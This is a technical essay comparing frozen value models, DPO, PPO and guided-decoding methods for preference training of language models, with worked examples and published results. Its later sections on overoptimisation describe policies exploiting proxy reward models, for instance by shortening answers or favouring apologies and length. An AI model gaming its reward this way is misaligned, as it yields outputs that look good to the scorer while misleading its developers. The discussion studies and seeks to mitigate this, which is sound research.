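The method also applies to tasks that DPO's derivation excludes. DPO requires both answers to start from the same prompt and run to the end, because otherwise the values at the start and end don't cancel. With regret preferences, this cancellation is unnecessary because the advantages already account for those values. Segments can therefore start in different states and stop early, and actions can have uncertain results. The formula becomes the DPO loss when a KL penalty replaces the bonus for randomness and the comparisons include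 only finished answers to the same prompt.

This greater range depends on people judging by regret, which the evidence supports only for simple games. The optimal policy in the formula also depends on the training setting $\beta$, so it may not match the one people have in mind. With a KL penalty, the formula predicts that people will prefer opening B to opening A when $\beta$ is 1, and A to B when $\beta$ is 0.2. Labellers don't know $\beta$, so their judgements of unfinished text can't change with it. Comparisons of finished answers avoid this problem because the predicted choices depend only on the final rewards.

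## Does the same preference data lead to the same policy?

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, DPO and the standard pipeline produce the same policy. Huang and colleagues make a similar claim for fitting a frozen value model directly to the preferences.

The two routes start from equal information, and an exact value function contains the reward function, because the Q-value of the last token is the reward. But the value of an unfinished answer depends on which policy finishes it, and this alone can lead the two routes to different policies, even if every estimate is exact. The ICLR version of the paper argues that one value model can serve every policy because rewards are "largely policy-invariant", since a solution's return depends on its quality and not on which policy wrote it. That reasoning holds only for finished answers.

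### Optimising the two-token example

Suppose a value model has learned the data policy's values perfectly, so A is worth 0.3, B is worth 0.6, and after A the token C is worth 1 and D is worth 0. Without a KL penalty, a policy that trains on these frozen values learns to write C after A, but it also learns to begin with B, because 0.6 is more than 0.3, and so it earns 0.6.

The other method keeps the reward model and refits the values as the policy improves. In each round below, a developer computes the current policy's exact values, then updates the policy to choose the highest-value token at every prefix.

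| Round | Policy whose values count | Value after A | Value after B | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data policy | 0.3 | 0.6 | B first, but C if the answer begins with A |
| 2 | Result of round 1 | 1 | 0.6 | A, then C |

The second policy earns 1. The frozen route stops after round 1.

The outcome is the same when the policy changes gradually, as it does in real training. If the policy follows the exact gradient in small steps, with one parameter for the choice between A and B and another for the choice between C and D, the probability of A first falls from 0.5 to about 0.39, while C becomes more likely after A. Once the probability of C after A passes 0.6, A is the better opening, and training with a refitted critic starts to make A more likely. With frozen values, A keeps becoming less likely until the policy always writes B.

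Refitting can fail if the policy stops writing A before it learns to follow A with C, because it then collects no evidence that A has improved. Long answers can also need many rounds of refitting. In the worst case, each round corrects only one more token, starting from the last and working back to the prompt, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

### The same example with a KL penalty

Now let the data policy be the reference policy and set $\beta$ to 0.25. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A and B have equal reference probabilities, so only the weights after each matter:

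$$\text{A: } 0.3\,e^{1/0.25} + 0.7\,e^{0} = 16.38 + 0.70 = 17.08 \qquad \text{B: } e^{0.6/0.25} = 11.02$$

The best policy therefore begins with A with probability $17.08/(17.08+11.02) = 0.61$ and follows it with C with probability $16.38/17.08 = 0.96$. Its expected reward is

$$0.61 \times 0.96 + 0.39 \times 0.6 = 0.82$$

Weighting the reference policy by the frozen average values gives different numbers for the first token:

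$$\text{A: } e^{0.3/0.25} = 3.32 \qquad \text{B: } e^{0.6/0.25} = 11.02$$

The probability of A is now $3.32/(3.32+11.02) = 0.23$. The probability of C after A is still 0.96, because at the last token the frozen values are the rewards. The expected reward is

$$0.23 \times 0.96 + 0.77 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

This policy also stays closer to the reference, so a fair comparison has to subtract the penalty.

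| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus 0.25 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Frozen average values | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Best policy | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The frozen values recover about two thirds of the possible improvement, and changing $\beta$ doesn't help much. With them, the expected reward peaks at about 0.69 when $\beta$ is near 0.3, then falls towards 0.6 as $\beta$ shrinks, while the best policy's reward keeps rising towards 1. With rewards on this scale and InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, one route produces a policy that almost always writes A, and the other produces one that almost always writes B.

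A single refit closes the gap when the KL coefficient is 0.25. Under the improved policy, the reward after A minus the remaining KL penalty is $0.96 - 0.25 \times 1.00 = 0.71$. Replacing 0.3 with 0.71 gives A a weight of 17.08, the same as in the best policy.

### One step of policy improvement

In offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, stopping after the first round is called one-step policy improvement. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) defines it as estimating the data policy's Q-values once, then optimising a policy against them while constraining it to stay near the data. DVPO does this when its value model can't distinguish the current policy from the ones that generated the training answers.

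*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) recommends one step of policy improvement but acknowledges that it doesn't reach the best policy in general. Whether it does depends on how much reward the data policy loses after each option. After A, the data policy averages 0.3 when it could earn 1, a shortfall of 0.7. After B, it averages 0.6, which is the most it could earn. One step picks B because its average is higher, even though A can earn more. If the data policy followed A with C more than 60% of the time, one step would pick A.

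One step is therefore enough when the data policy finishes nearly as well as possible, or when it wastes about the same amount whichever token comes next. It is also nearly enough when the KL penalty is strong. The soft-optimal value of a prefix is roughly

$$V^{*}(s) \approx \text{mean reward} + \frac{\text{variance of reward}}{2\beta}$$

with both taken over the reference policy's continuations. At a $\beta$ of 1 the correction for A is about 0.1, and the two routes write A with probabilities of 0.43 and 0.45. As $\beta$ falls the correction grows, and below about 0.38 the best policy prefers A while the frozen averages still favour B.

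In practice, one step of policy improvement often works better than several. To rule out differences in implementation, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one-step, multi-step and continuously iterating versions of the same algorithm on D4RL, a set of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. With medium-quality data for a hopping robot, the one-step version scored 83.3, the multi-step version 53.0 and the iterating version 54.2. With random data for a running robot, the one-step version scored lowest, at 6.9, compared with 13.7 for the multi-step version and 16.3 for the iterating version.

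Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failures of iteration to having little data on how a different policy would perform, and to repeated optimisation against the same estimates, which keeps selecting actions whose values are overestimated. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) adds that value estimates for poorly represented actions become training targets for the values of earlier states, which spreads the error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend one step when the data policy is already fairly good but its data don't cover the alternatives, and iteration when the dataset is large and varied.

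A supervised language model fits the first description, but preference training differs from robot data. The developer has a reward model that can score any new answer, and also knows exactly what appending a token does. Refitting a critic therefore doesn't require guessing the new policy's values from old recordings. The reward model still has errors, which repeated optimisation can also exploit.

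The results for DVPO suggest that this trade can favour the frozen model. The ICLR version of the paper adds comparisons with PPO and GRPO. Starting from the Llama 3 8B instruction model, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard and 42.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.3 and 35.0 for PPO. Starting from Mistral, the AlpacaEval scores were 27.4 for DVPO, 19.6 for PPO and 27.2 for GRPO. DVPO's leads over PPO on AlpacaEval, both more than 7 points on 805 prompts, are probably too large to be sampling error, although each score seems to come from a single training run. So the two routes led to different policies here too, and the one trained with frozen values did better than PPO's. This is compatible with the example, where every estimate is exact. PPO's critic is far from exact, so a method with a worse target can still do better if it gets closer to that target.

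### Recovering rewards from values

The proof of the equivalence lemma also runs in the opposite direction, from values back to rewards. If one converts into the other without loss, freezing the value model looks harmless. The conversion rearranges the Bellman equation, which says that a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected Q-value of the next token:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

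Here $s'$ is the prefix after appending $a$, and the sum is zero if the answer has ended. The policy $\pi$ must be the one whose values $Q$ gives. Huang and colleagues use the policy being trained, which is consistent because they assume $Q$ is accurate for that policy. But if $Q$ is frozen before training, it gives the values of the data policy.

Suppose training has raised the probability of C after A to 0.9. The table shows what the formula recovers from the frozen values 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 0 under each choice of $\pi$.

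| Recovered reward | With the data policy | With the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 |
| A then C, total | 1 | 0.4 |
| A then D, total | 0 | −0.6 |
| B, total | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The totals are correct with the data policy, but with the current policy, A receives a false penalty of 0.6, which puts A then C below B. Answers that begin with A now average $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times (-0.6) = 0.3$, the same as the frozen value. The converted rewards still depend on the old continuation, so optimising them would lead to B again.

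Approximation error makes the recovered rewards inaccurate even when the policy is right. Each recovered reward before the last token should be zero, but it is the difference between two estimates, the second of which is averaged over the next tokens. If the estimates have independent errors of about 0.05 and the averaging removes most of the error in the second, each recovered reward is off by about 0.05. Over 500 tokens, these errors add up to about $0.05 \times \sqrt{500} = 1.1$, which is more than the gap between the best and worst answers in the example.

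A developer can avoid both problems by using only the last value, which scores the whole answer. That score contains a single error and requires no choice of continuation policy. RFPO, which trained on a frozen critic instead of a mathematics checker, used the critic's output this way. But the value model then serves as a reward model, and something else has to supply up-to-date values for the earlier tokens.

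### Controlled Decoding and the data policy's values

Some methods use frozen average values without training the policy. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a second network, the prefix scorer, to predict the expected reward if the original model finishes the answer. At each step, they multiply the original model's probability for each token by $e^{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the scorer's output after that token, and rescale the results so they sum to one.

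This is the calculation that gave A a probability of 0.23. Mudgal and colleagues correctly prove that it is optimal, but for a different objective from the usual one. At each token, their objective trades the gain in expected reward against that token's KL divergence. It assumes that the original model writes everything afterwards, but the method steers every later token too. They note that their token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective of RLHF and DPO.

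The method also has a variant that works in blocks. The original model writes several candidate continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the method keeps the one with the highest value. This variant used up to ten times fewer candidates to match the reward of choosing among complete answers. Longer blocks leave less of the answer for the value function to predict. If a block covers the whole answer, as two tokens would in the example, the scorer evaluates the answer with C or D already in it, so the choice no longer depends on how the data policy would continue.

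Zhou and colleagues mainly criticize Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling, a similar method by Han and colleagues. Both methods guide the reference policy with its own average values, which they fit by squared error to a fixed dataset. The counterexample is a more extreme version of the two-token one. The left branch always earns 0.1. In the right branch, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.05. As the KL penalty weakens toward zero, a policy guided by these averages ends up always going left and earning 0.1, while the best policy goes right and earns 1.

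A second theorem in the paper compares how far the two methods move from the reference policy in this tree. It gives the best policy's KL divergence as $\log(1/p_R)$, where $p_R$ is the reference probability of going right. This omits the second choice, where always taking a path that the reference policy takes 5% of the time adds $\log 20$, about 3. Guidance by averages therefore has the larger divergence only if the reference policy goes right more than 20 times as often as it goes left.

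### Q♯

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q♯ (pronounced "Q sharp"), also steers an unchanged reference policy, but with soft-optimal values. The guided policy begins each training answer, and the reference policy finishes it from a random point, which keeps the target fixed. The network learns to predict the final score from every prefix that ends after the switch. Each round refits the network to all the data so far and uses the new predictions to define the next guided policy. Two rounds were enough in the experiments. The network predicts the whole distribution of scores, which doesn't depend on $\beta$, so a developer can change the strength of the penalty without refitting.

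One test uses star-graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node and the model has to write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining on this task teaches the model to pick a first node at random and follow its path to the end. With five paths, this shortcut works a fifth of the time. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives exact accuracies for several methods.

| Method | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 3 paths, length 8 |
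|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Controlled Decoding | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Q♯ | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |

Value-based methods corrected the shortcut, while policy training did not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer has trouble unlearning the shortcut. Controlled Decoding, which uses average values, did slightly better than Q♯, which uses soft-optimal values, so the results don't favour soft-optimal values. This is expected on this task because the pretrained model follows any path correctly once it has chosen the first node. The average value is therefore already near 1 for the right first node and near 0 for the others, which is enough to identify the right one.

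Math problems allow a better comparison. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network to guide 8-billion-parameter models on GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Each cell shows accuracy, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Task and model | Unguided | Average values | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.4) | 78.4 (2.7) |
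| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.4) | 85.1 (3.7) |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.3) | 27.1 (7.1) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.7) |

The accuracy gains over average values are between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The MATH test has only 500 problems, so its standard error of about 2 points could account for most of the gain there. Other parts of Q♯ may also contribute to the gains. In separate validation runs, replacing squared error with a distributional loss added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and the second round of data added about 1 more.

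The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, and it follows from the formulas. When the reward is 1 or 0, both methods weight a prefix only by its chance of success, $p$. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Zhou and colleagues use for Q♯, the soft-optimal weight is almost proportional to $p$, while the weight from averages is $e^{10p}$. If two prefixes have chances of 0.9 and 0.5, Q♯ favours the better one by a factor of 1.8, and averages at the same $\beta$ favour it by a factor of 55. If the chances are 0.02 and 0.01, the factors are 2 and 1.1. Guidance by averages therefore departs furthest from the reference when both prefixes are promising, and barely departs from it on hard problems, where the choice between prefixes matters most.

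### The frozen value function that suffices

A single frozen value function can therefore be enough in principle, provided it holds soft-optimal values. These depend on the reward, the reference policy and $\beta$, which are all fixed during training, so the values stay correct throughout. In the example at $\beta = 0.25$, the soft-optimal value is 0.71 after A and 0.60 after B. A policy that reweights the reference policy by these values writes A with probability 0.61 from the start.

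This makes the idea behind DVPO workable, but not with its current loss, which fits averages. A developer would have to fit the exponentiated scores or the whole distribution of scores. The continuations would also have to come from the reference policy, whereas DVPO's training answers come from several models. Labels of +1 and −1 wouldn't be enough, because the formula depends on the sizes of the rewards, not only on which answer won.

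Soft-optimal values are also harder to estimate when $\beta$ is small, because a few high-reward continuations then determine the result. In Zhou and colleagues' tree, ten sampled continuations of the right branch contain no success 60% of the time, which makes the branch look worthless. When rewards are 0 or 1, the error bound in their convergence guarantee grows as the reference policy's chance of success falls. Overrating a continuation is as damaging as missing one. If the reward model wrongly gives a reward of 2 to an answer that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, that answer contributes $0.01 \times e^{8} \approx 30$ to a weight at $\beta = 0.25$, more than A and B combined in the example.

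### Are rewards easier to learn than values?

Two methods can have the same information and still differ in how easily they learn from it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this for a related pair of methods, fitting a policy directly to preferences and fitting a reward model first. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward models can express the same set of scores as the policies. Yet in published comparisons, fitting a reward model first usually works better, even though the extra step can only lose information.

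Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference in summarisation models, using the same optimiser for both routes to rule out the algorithm as an explanation. They found evidence that several other explanations, including better regularisation towards the starting policy and the wider range of data available for reward models, can't fully account for it. They present one hypothesis as having the least evidence against it, which is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. When that is true, limited data are enough to find a simple reward function that fits, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for such reward functions, whereas fitting a policy directly to the labels has no such restriction. The hypothesis applies only to tasks where judging is easier.

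The same argument applies to value functions. A reward model has to score a finished text, whereas an exact value function has to do that at the last token and also predict how a particular policy will finish every prefix. Soft-optimal values are even harder to learn, because together with the reference policy they determine the best policy. Learning them from preferences is therefore about as hard as learning the policy from preferences. If Swamy and colleagues are right, it is better to fit a reward model to the labels first and then compute the values from it by sampling, as Q♯ does, which takes computing time but no additional human labels.

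In return, a value function gets a target at every token, so the network may learn more about each answer. It also doesn't have to be exact, because the policy only needs the better next token to have the higher value. In the most direct comparison, Huang and colleagues fitted a value model and an ordinary reward model to the same data, combined the token values into one score per answer, and tested both models on RewardBench.

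| Starting model | Fitted as | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Value model | 88.3 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reward model | 95.5 | 58.5 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Value model | 75.4 | 61.4 | 66.7 | 64.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Reward model | 93.8 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 60.3 |

The reward model and the value model have similar average scores, but training on the same labels gave them quite different strengths. With the two starting models, the reward model leads by 7 and 18 points on easy chat, while the value model leads by 9 points on hard chat in both cases. So neither is easier to learn across the board, and a policy trained on one would probably have different strengths from a policy trained on the other.

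Bobbili and colleagues report evidence against using reward models. Their method, PITA, estimates soft-optimal values from preferences alone. At each prefix, the network learns how often other continuations beat the reference policy's most likely continuation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning give the reward gap that the soft-optimal formula needs. On GSM8K, PITA reached 77.1%, while fitting a reward model to preferences and then running Q♯ reached 67.2%, below the unguided model's 69.1%.

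PITA keeps collecting new preference labels on fresh continuations as it trains, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test equal data. The pipeline also makes the model worse than no guidance at all, which suggests a badly fitted reward model, and Bobbili and colleagues found the pipeline's results very sensitive to how they trained that reward model. As a shortcut, PITA's network learns only the mean of the win rates after a prefix instead of their distribution, which brings back the problem with averages. In the two-token example, with B as the fixed opponent, A then C wins 60% of the time and A then D wins 35%, for an average of 43%. Converting that average to log-odds and weighting at $\beta = 0.25$ gives A a probability of 0.24, almost the same as with frozen average values and far below the best policy's 0.61.

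## How frozen models hold up as the policy changes

In the two-token example, frozen values led to a worse policy even though every estimate was exact. Real networks also make errors, and they tend to make more as training moves the policy towards text that the labelled data don't cover. These errors are the only problem for a frozen reward model, because the correct score for an answer doesn't depend on the policy. A frozen value function makes these errors too, but its estimates also become outdated, because the correct values of even familiar prefixes change with the policy.

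### Two kinds of drift

The error of a frozen value function $\hat V$ at a prefix $s$ has two parts:

$$\hat V(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \big[\hat V(s) - V^{\text{data}}(s)\big] + \big[V^{\text{data}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the fitting error, and a reward model has an equivalent error on finished answers. The second is how out of date the value is. It is zero when training begins, and after that, more data from the old policy or a larger network can't reduce it.

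If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the size of the second part to $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, where the KL divergence measures how differently the current policy and the data policy continue from $s$. The table shows both as the policy learns to write C after A.

| Probability of C after A | Correct value after A | Frozen value | Change since the fit | Pinsker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
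| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

In every row, the correct rewards are still 1 for A then C and 0 for A then D. The limit is tight here, but it reaches 1, the full range of the reward, when the KL divergence over the remaining tokens reaches 2, so it is usually uninformative for a long answer.

The two parts of the error tend to have opposite signs. Training steers the policy towards text that the network overrates, so fitting errors mostly make the estimates for the policy's own answers too high. Out-of-date values are mostly too low, because the policy has become better at finishing answers since the network was fitted. Overestimates teach the policy bad behaviour. Underestimates are harder to notice, because they make the policy miss good choices, such as opening with A, without making its answers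 look wrong.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

Measuring overoptimisation with human judgements would require many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

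The gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting that policy's score to 0, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant that sets how quickly the gains erode, not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

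Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ barely changed in the reinforcement-learning runs, so a larger reward model mainly delays the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their PPO settings.

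The gold score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse on the kinds of answers the policy is shifting toward. If the proxy is just the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true reward, but by less than the proxy score rises. Errors can get worse when, for example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy's hidden states (its internal activations) were clearly different when it was exploiting the reward model, and the paper's method uses them to adapt the reward model during training.

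DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best of $n$ such draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ lets a policy choose among roughly $e^K$ answers. $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers, of which a fraction $p$ suits the current prompt. The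 possible gain is therefore at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ gives no further gain. Extra labels raise the ceiling very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 8%.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 sampled answers to each of 128 new prompts. The quantity measured was each proxy's highest gold score as best-of-n sampling became more selective. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that the peaks grow slowly with $M$. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% leaves out the runs with noisy labels, where the figure was 94.7% to 96.3%.

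The team enlarged the experiment's dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8. PPO can move the policy much further. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, a two-hundredth of InstructGPT's, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the simulated labeller. When the reward model was fitted only once, to answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold score collapsed and became negative after the KL divergence passed about 200.

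### Whether a value model offers more to exploit

A limited search found no study that traces such a curve for a policy trained on frozen values. The nearest work, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), trains a network to predict a robot's chance of success and turns its predictions into a reward. The network is either kept fixed or periodically updated on new attempts. The paper reports a stronger learning signal than PPO's own critic gives, but that doesn't establish how long the fixed version stays reliable.

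In Li and colleagues' RFPO experiment, a policy exploited a frozen critic by shortening its answers. Its only reward was the critic's output at the last token, so the failure resembles that of an ordinary reward model and provides little evidence about the critic's values in the middle of an answer.

The risk from those intermediate values depends on how training uses them. When $\lambda = 1$, the policy gains nothing by reaching an overrated prefix, but in DVPO it can gain by producing any overrated token.

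Suppose a network badly overrates one in 10,000 texts, whether complete or partial. A 500-token answer has one final score but 500 prefix values. If errors were independent, about 5% of answers would have at least one inflated prefix value, while 0.01% would have an inflated final score. But an inflated final score reinforces all 500 tokens and an inflated prefix value reinforces only one, so each signal would wrongly reinforce an average of 0.05 tokens per answer.

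A policy can probably learn to exploit the value model's mistakes more easily than a reward model's, because the undeserved credit falls on the same token every time. A final score that is too high spreads that credit over hundreds of tokens, most of which had nothing to do with the mistake. In DVPO, a bad ending also can't cancel the credit for an overrated opening.

However, out-of-date values can hold the policy back, and a policy that moves less generates less unfamiliar text. In the KL-penalised version of the two-token example, the policy trained on frozen averages ended with a KL divergence of 0.38, compared with 0.63 for the best policy. A frozen value model might therefore start to mislead the policy after less movement but still do less damage over a whole run.

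A developer could settle this with the gold-model design by fitting a reward model and a DVPO value model to the same gold labels, training a policy on each, and plotting the gold score against KL divergence. DVPO's published tests, including the one that varied the KL penalty, report only final benchmark scores, which don't show where quality would start to fall.

### Refitting values to the guided policy

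In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address out-of-date values in guided decoding, the family of methods that includes Controlled Decoding and Q♯. Their method, Iterative Value Refinement, samples four answers to each prompt from the base model, scores them with a reward model and fits a value function to the scores. It then samples new answers from the guided model, scores them with the same reward model and refits the value function. Liu, Li and colleagues used two rounds.

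In the second round they multiplied each token's base probability by $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the value after that token, and then rescaled. In the two-token example, this raises the probability of C after A from 0.3 to 0.76, so the second fit gives A a value of 0.76 instead of 0.3. A now ranks above B, and the guided model begins with A 58% of the time instead of 35%. This is too often, because a weight of $e^{2V}$ corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.5, at which the best policy begins with A 47% of the time. The model overshoots because the refitted average leaves out the KL divergence from choosing C so often.

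GPT-4 preferred the refined system's answers to the base model's in 77.52% of comparisons on multi-turn dialogue. That figure covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the second round contributed. Refitting needs no new human labels, but it leaves the reward model's errors in place. The later samples come from regions where the reward model gives high scores, some of which may be undeserved. Liu and colleagues included the GPT-4 comparison partly to check for this.

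### Value models trained on many policies

Another approach is to train a value model on many policies so that it can make predictions for a new one. Zhang and colleagues did this with $V_0$, which predicts a policy's success on a prompt from 256 earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one. While training three policies, they saved about 247 versions of each and used ten attempts per prompt to estimate each version's success rate.

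A network trained on many policies can reduce its loss by predicting a high value for every prompt when the policy is strong, because the list alone shows whether the policy is strong or weak. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues added a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of prompts with the same list, one that the policy solved and one that it failed. The policy's overall strength cancels in each pair, so the network has to learn which prompts that policy is more likely to fail.

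In the most relevant test, a frozen model predicts which of two versions of a policy does better on the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Policy | Ordinary value model | Refitted from scratch at every step | $V_0$ | Ordinary, new prompts | $V_0$, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67.5 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 46.7 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.0 | 79.2 | 88.4 | 30.4 | 80.4 |
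| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 50.7 | 84.0 |

$V_0$ tracks the changing policy better than the value model that keeps training, even on prompts new to both. But $V_0$ is worse at predicting which prompts a policy will solve when those prompts are new. Its probability of ranking a solved prompt above a failed one falls from roughly 0.9 in the standard test to about 0.7 on new prompts, so much of its success in the standard test came from having seen the same prompts with other versions of the policy. The value model that keeps training falls to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance.

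All of these predictions are made at the prompt. Extending the method to prefixes would require information about how a policy continues them, not only how often it succeeds, and Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work. Even at the prompt, the successor, *$V_{0.5}$*, combines the pretrained prediction with the rewards of a few fresh answers, which introduces a small, bounded bias but reduces noise.

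### Fitting rewards pessimistically

A developer can also make the reward model itself less exploitable. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that many reward functions fit a limited set of comparisons almost equally well. Their method, VPO, prefers the ones that promise the least. With fixed data, it chooses the reward function that minimises

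$$L(r) + \alpha J^{*}(r)$$

where $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and $J^{*}(r)$ is the highest average KL-penalised reward that any policy could earn if $r$ were correct. An overrated answer raises $J^{*}$, because a policy could profit from writing it. Keeping it overrated therefore costs something unless the labels support it.

This works only with one more condition, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and training could lower $J^{*}$ without limit by subtracting a huge number from every score. VPO prevents this by fixing the average reward of a chosen set of answers at zero. If those answers come from the reference policy, $J^{*}$ equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the best policy for $r$, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. The method can then skip the separate reward model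 and train the policy directly by adding this term to the DPO loss. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does as well as possible against an unfavourable reward function, where a reward function is penalised for fitting the labels badly.

In the earlier example, where labellers compared only A then C with B, plain DPO can end up writing A then D 90% of the time. With a small amount of VPO's pessimism, the policy writes A then D 35% of the time, exactly as often as the reference policy, because any change would raise the penalty without improving the fit. The implied score for A then D is still wrong. At a $\beta$ of 0.25, it is 0.16 above B's, although the true reward is 0.6 below B's.

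The fixed-data test used 3,357 preference pairs made from multiple-choice science questions with known answers. DPO's accuracy declined with longer training, while VPO's held steady. Cen and colleagues present this result as training curves for three models, without a table of scores. A multiple-choice task also gives a policy few ways to exploit a reward.

The "value" in VPO's name is the reward the best policy would earn overall, not a value fitted to each prefix. The method therefore limits errors in evaluating finished answers but doesn't address cases where a prefix's correct value has changed.

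### When new labels arrive

New labels on the policy's latest answers correct a reward model where it has started to fail. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict how much this should help. If $k$ rounds of labelling each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the logarithm in each round applies only to $d/k$, and the total becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\beta d$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\beta d$. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

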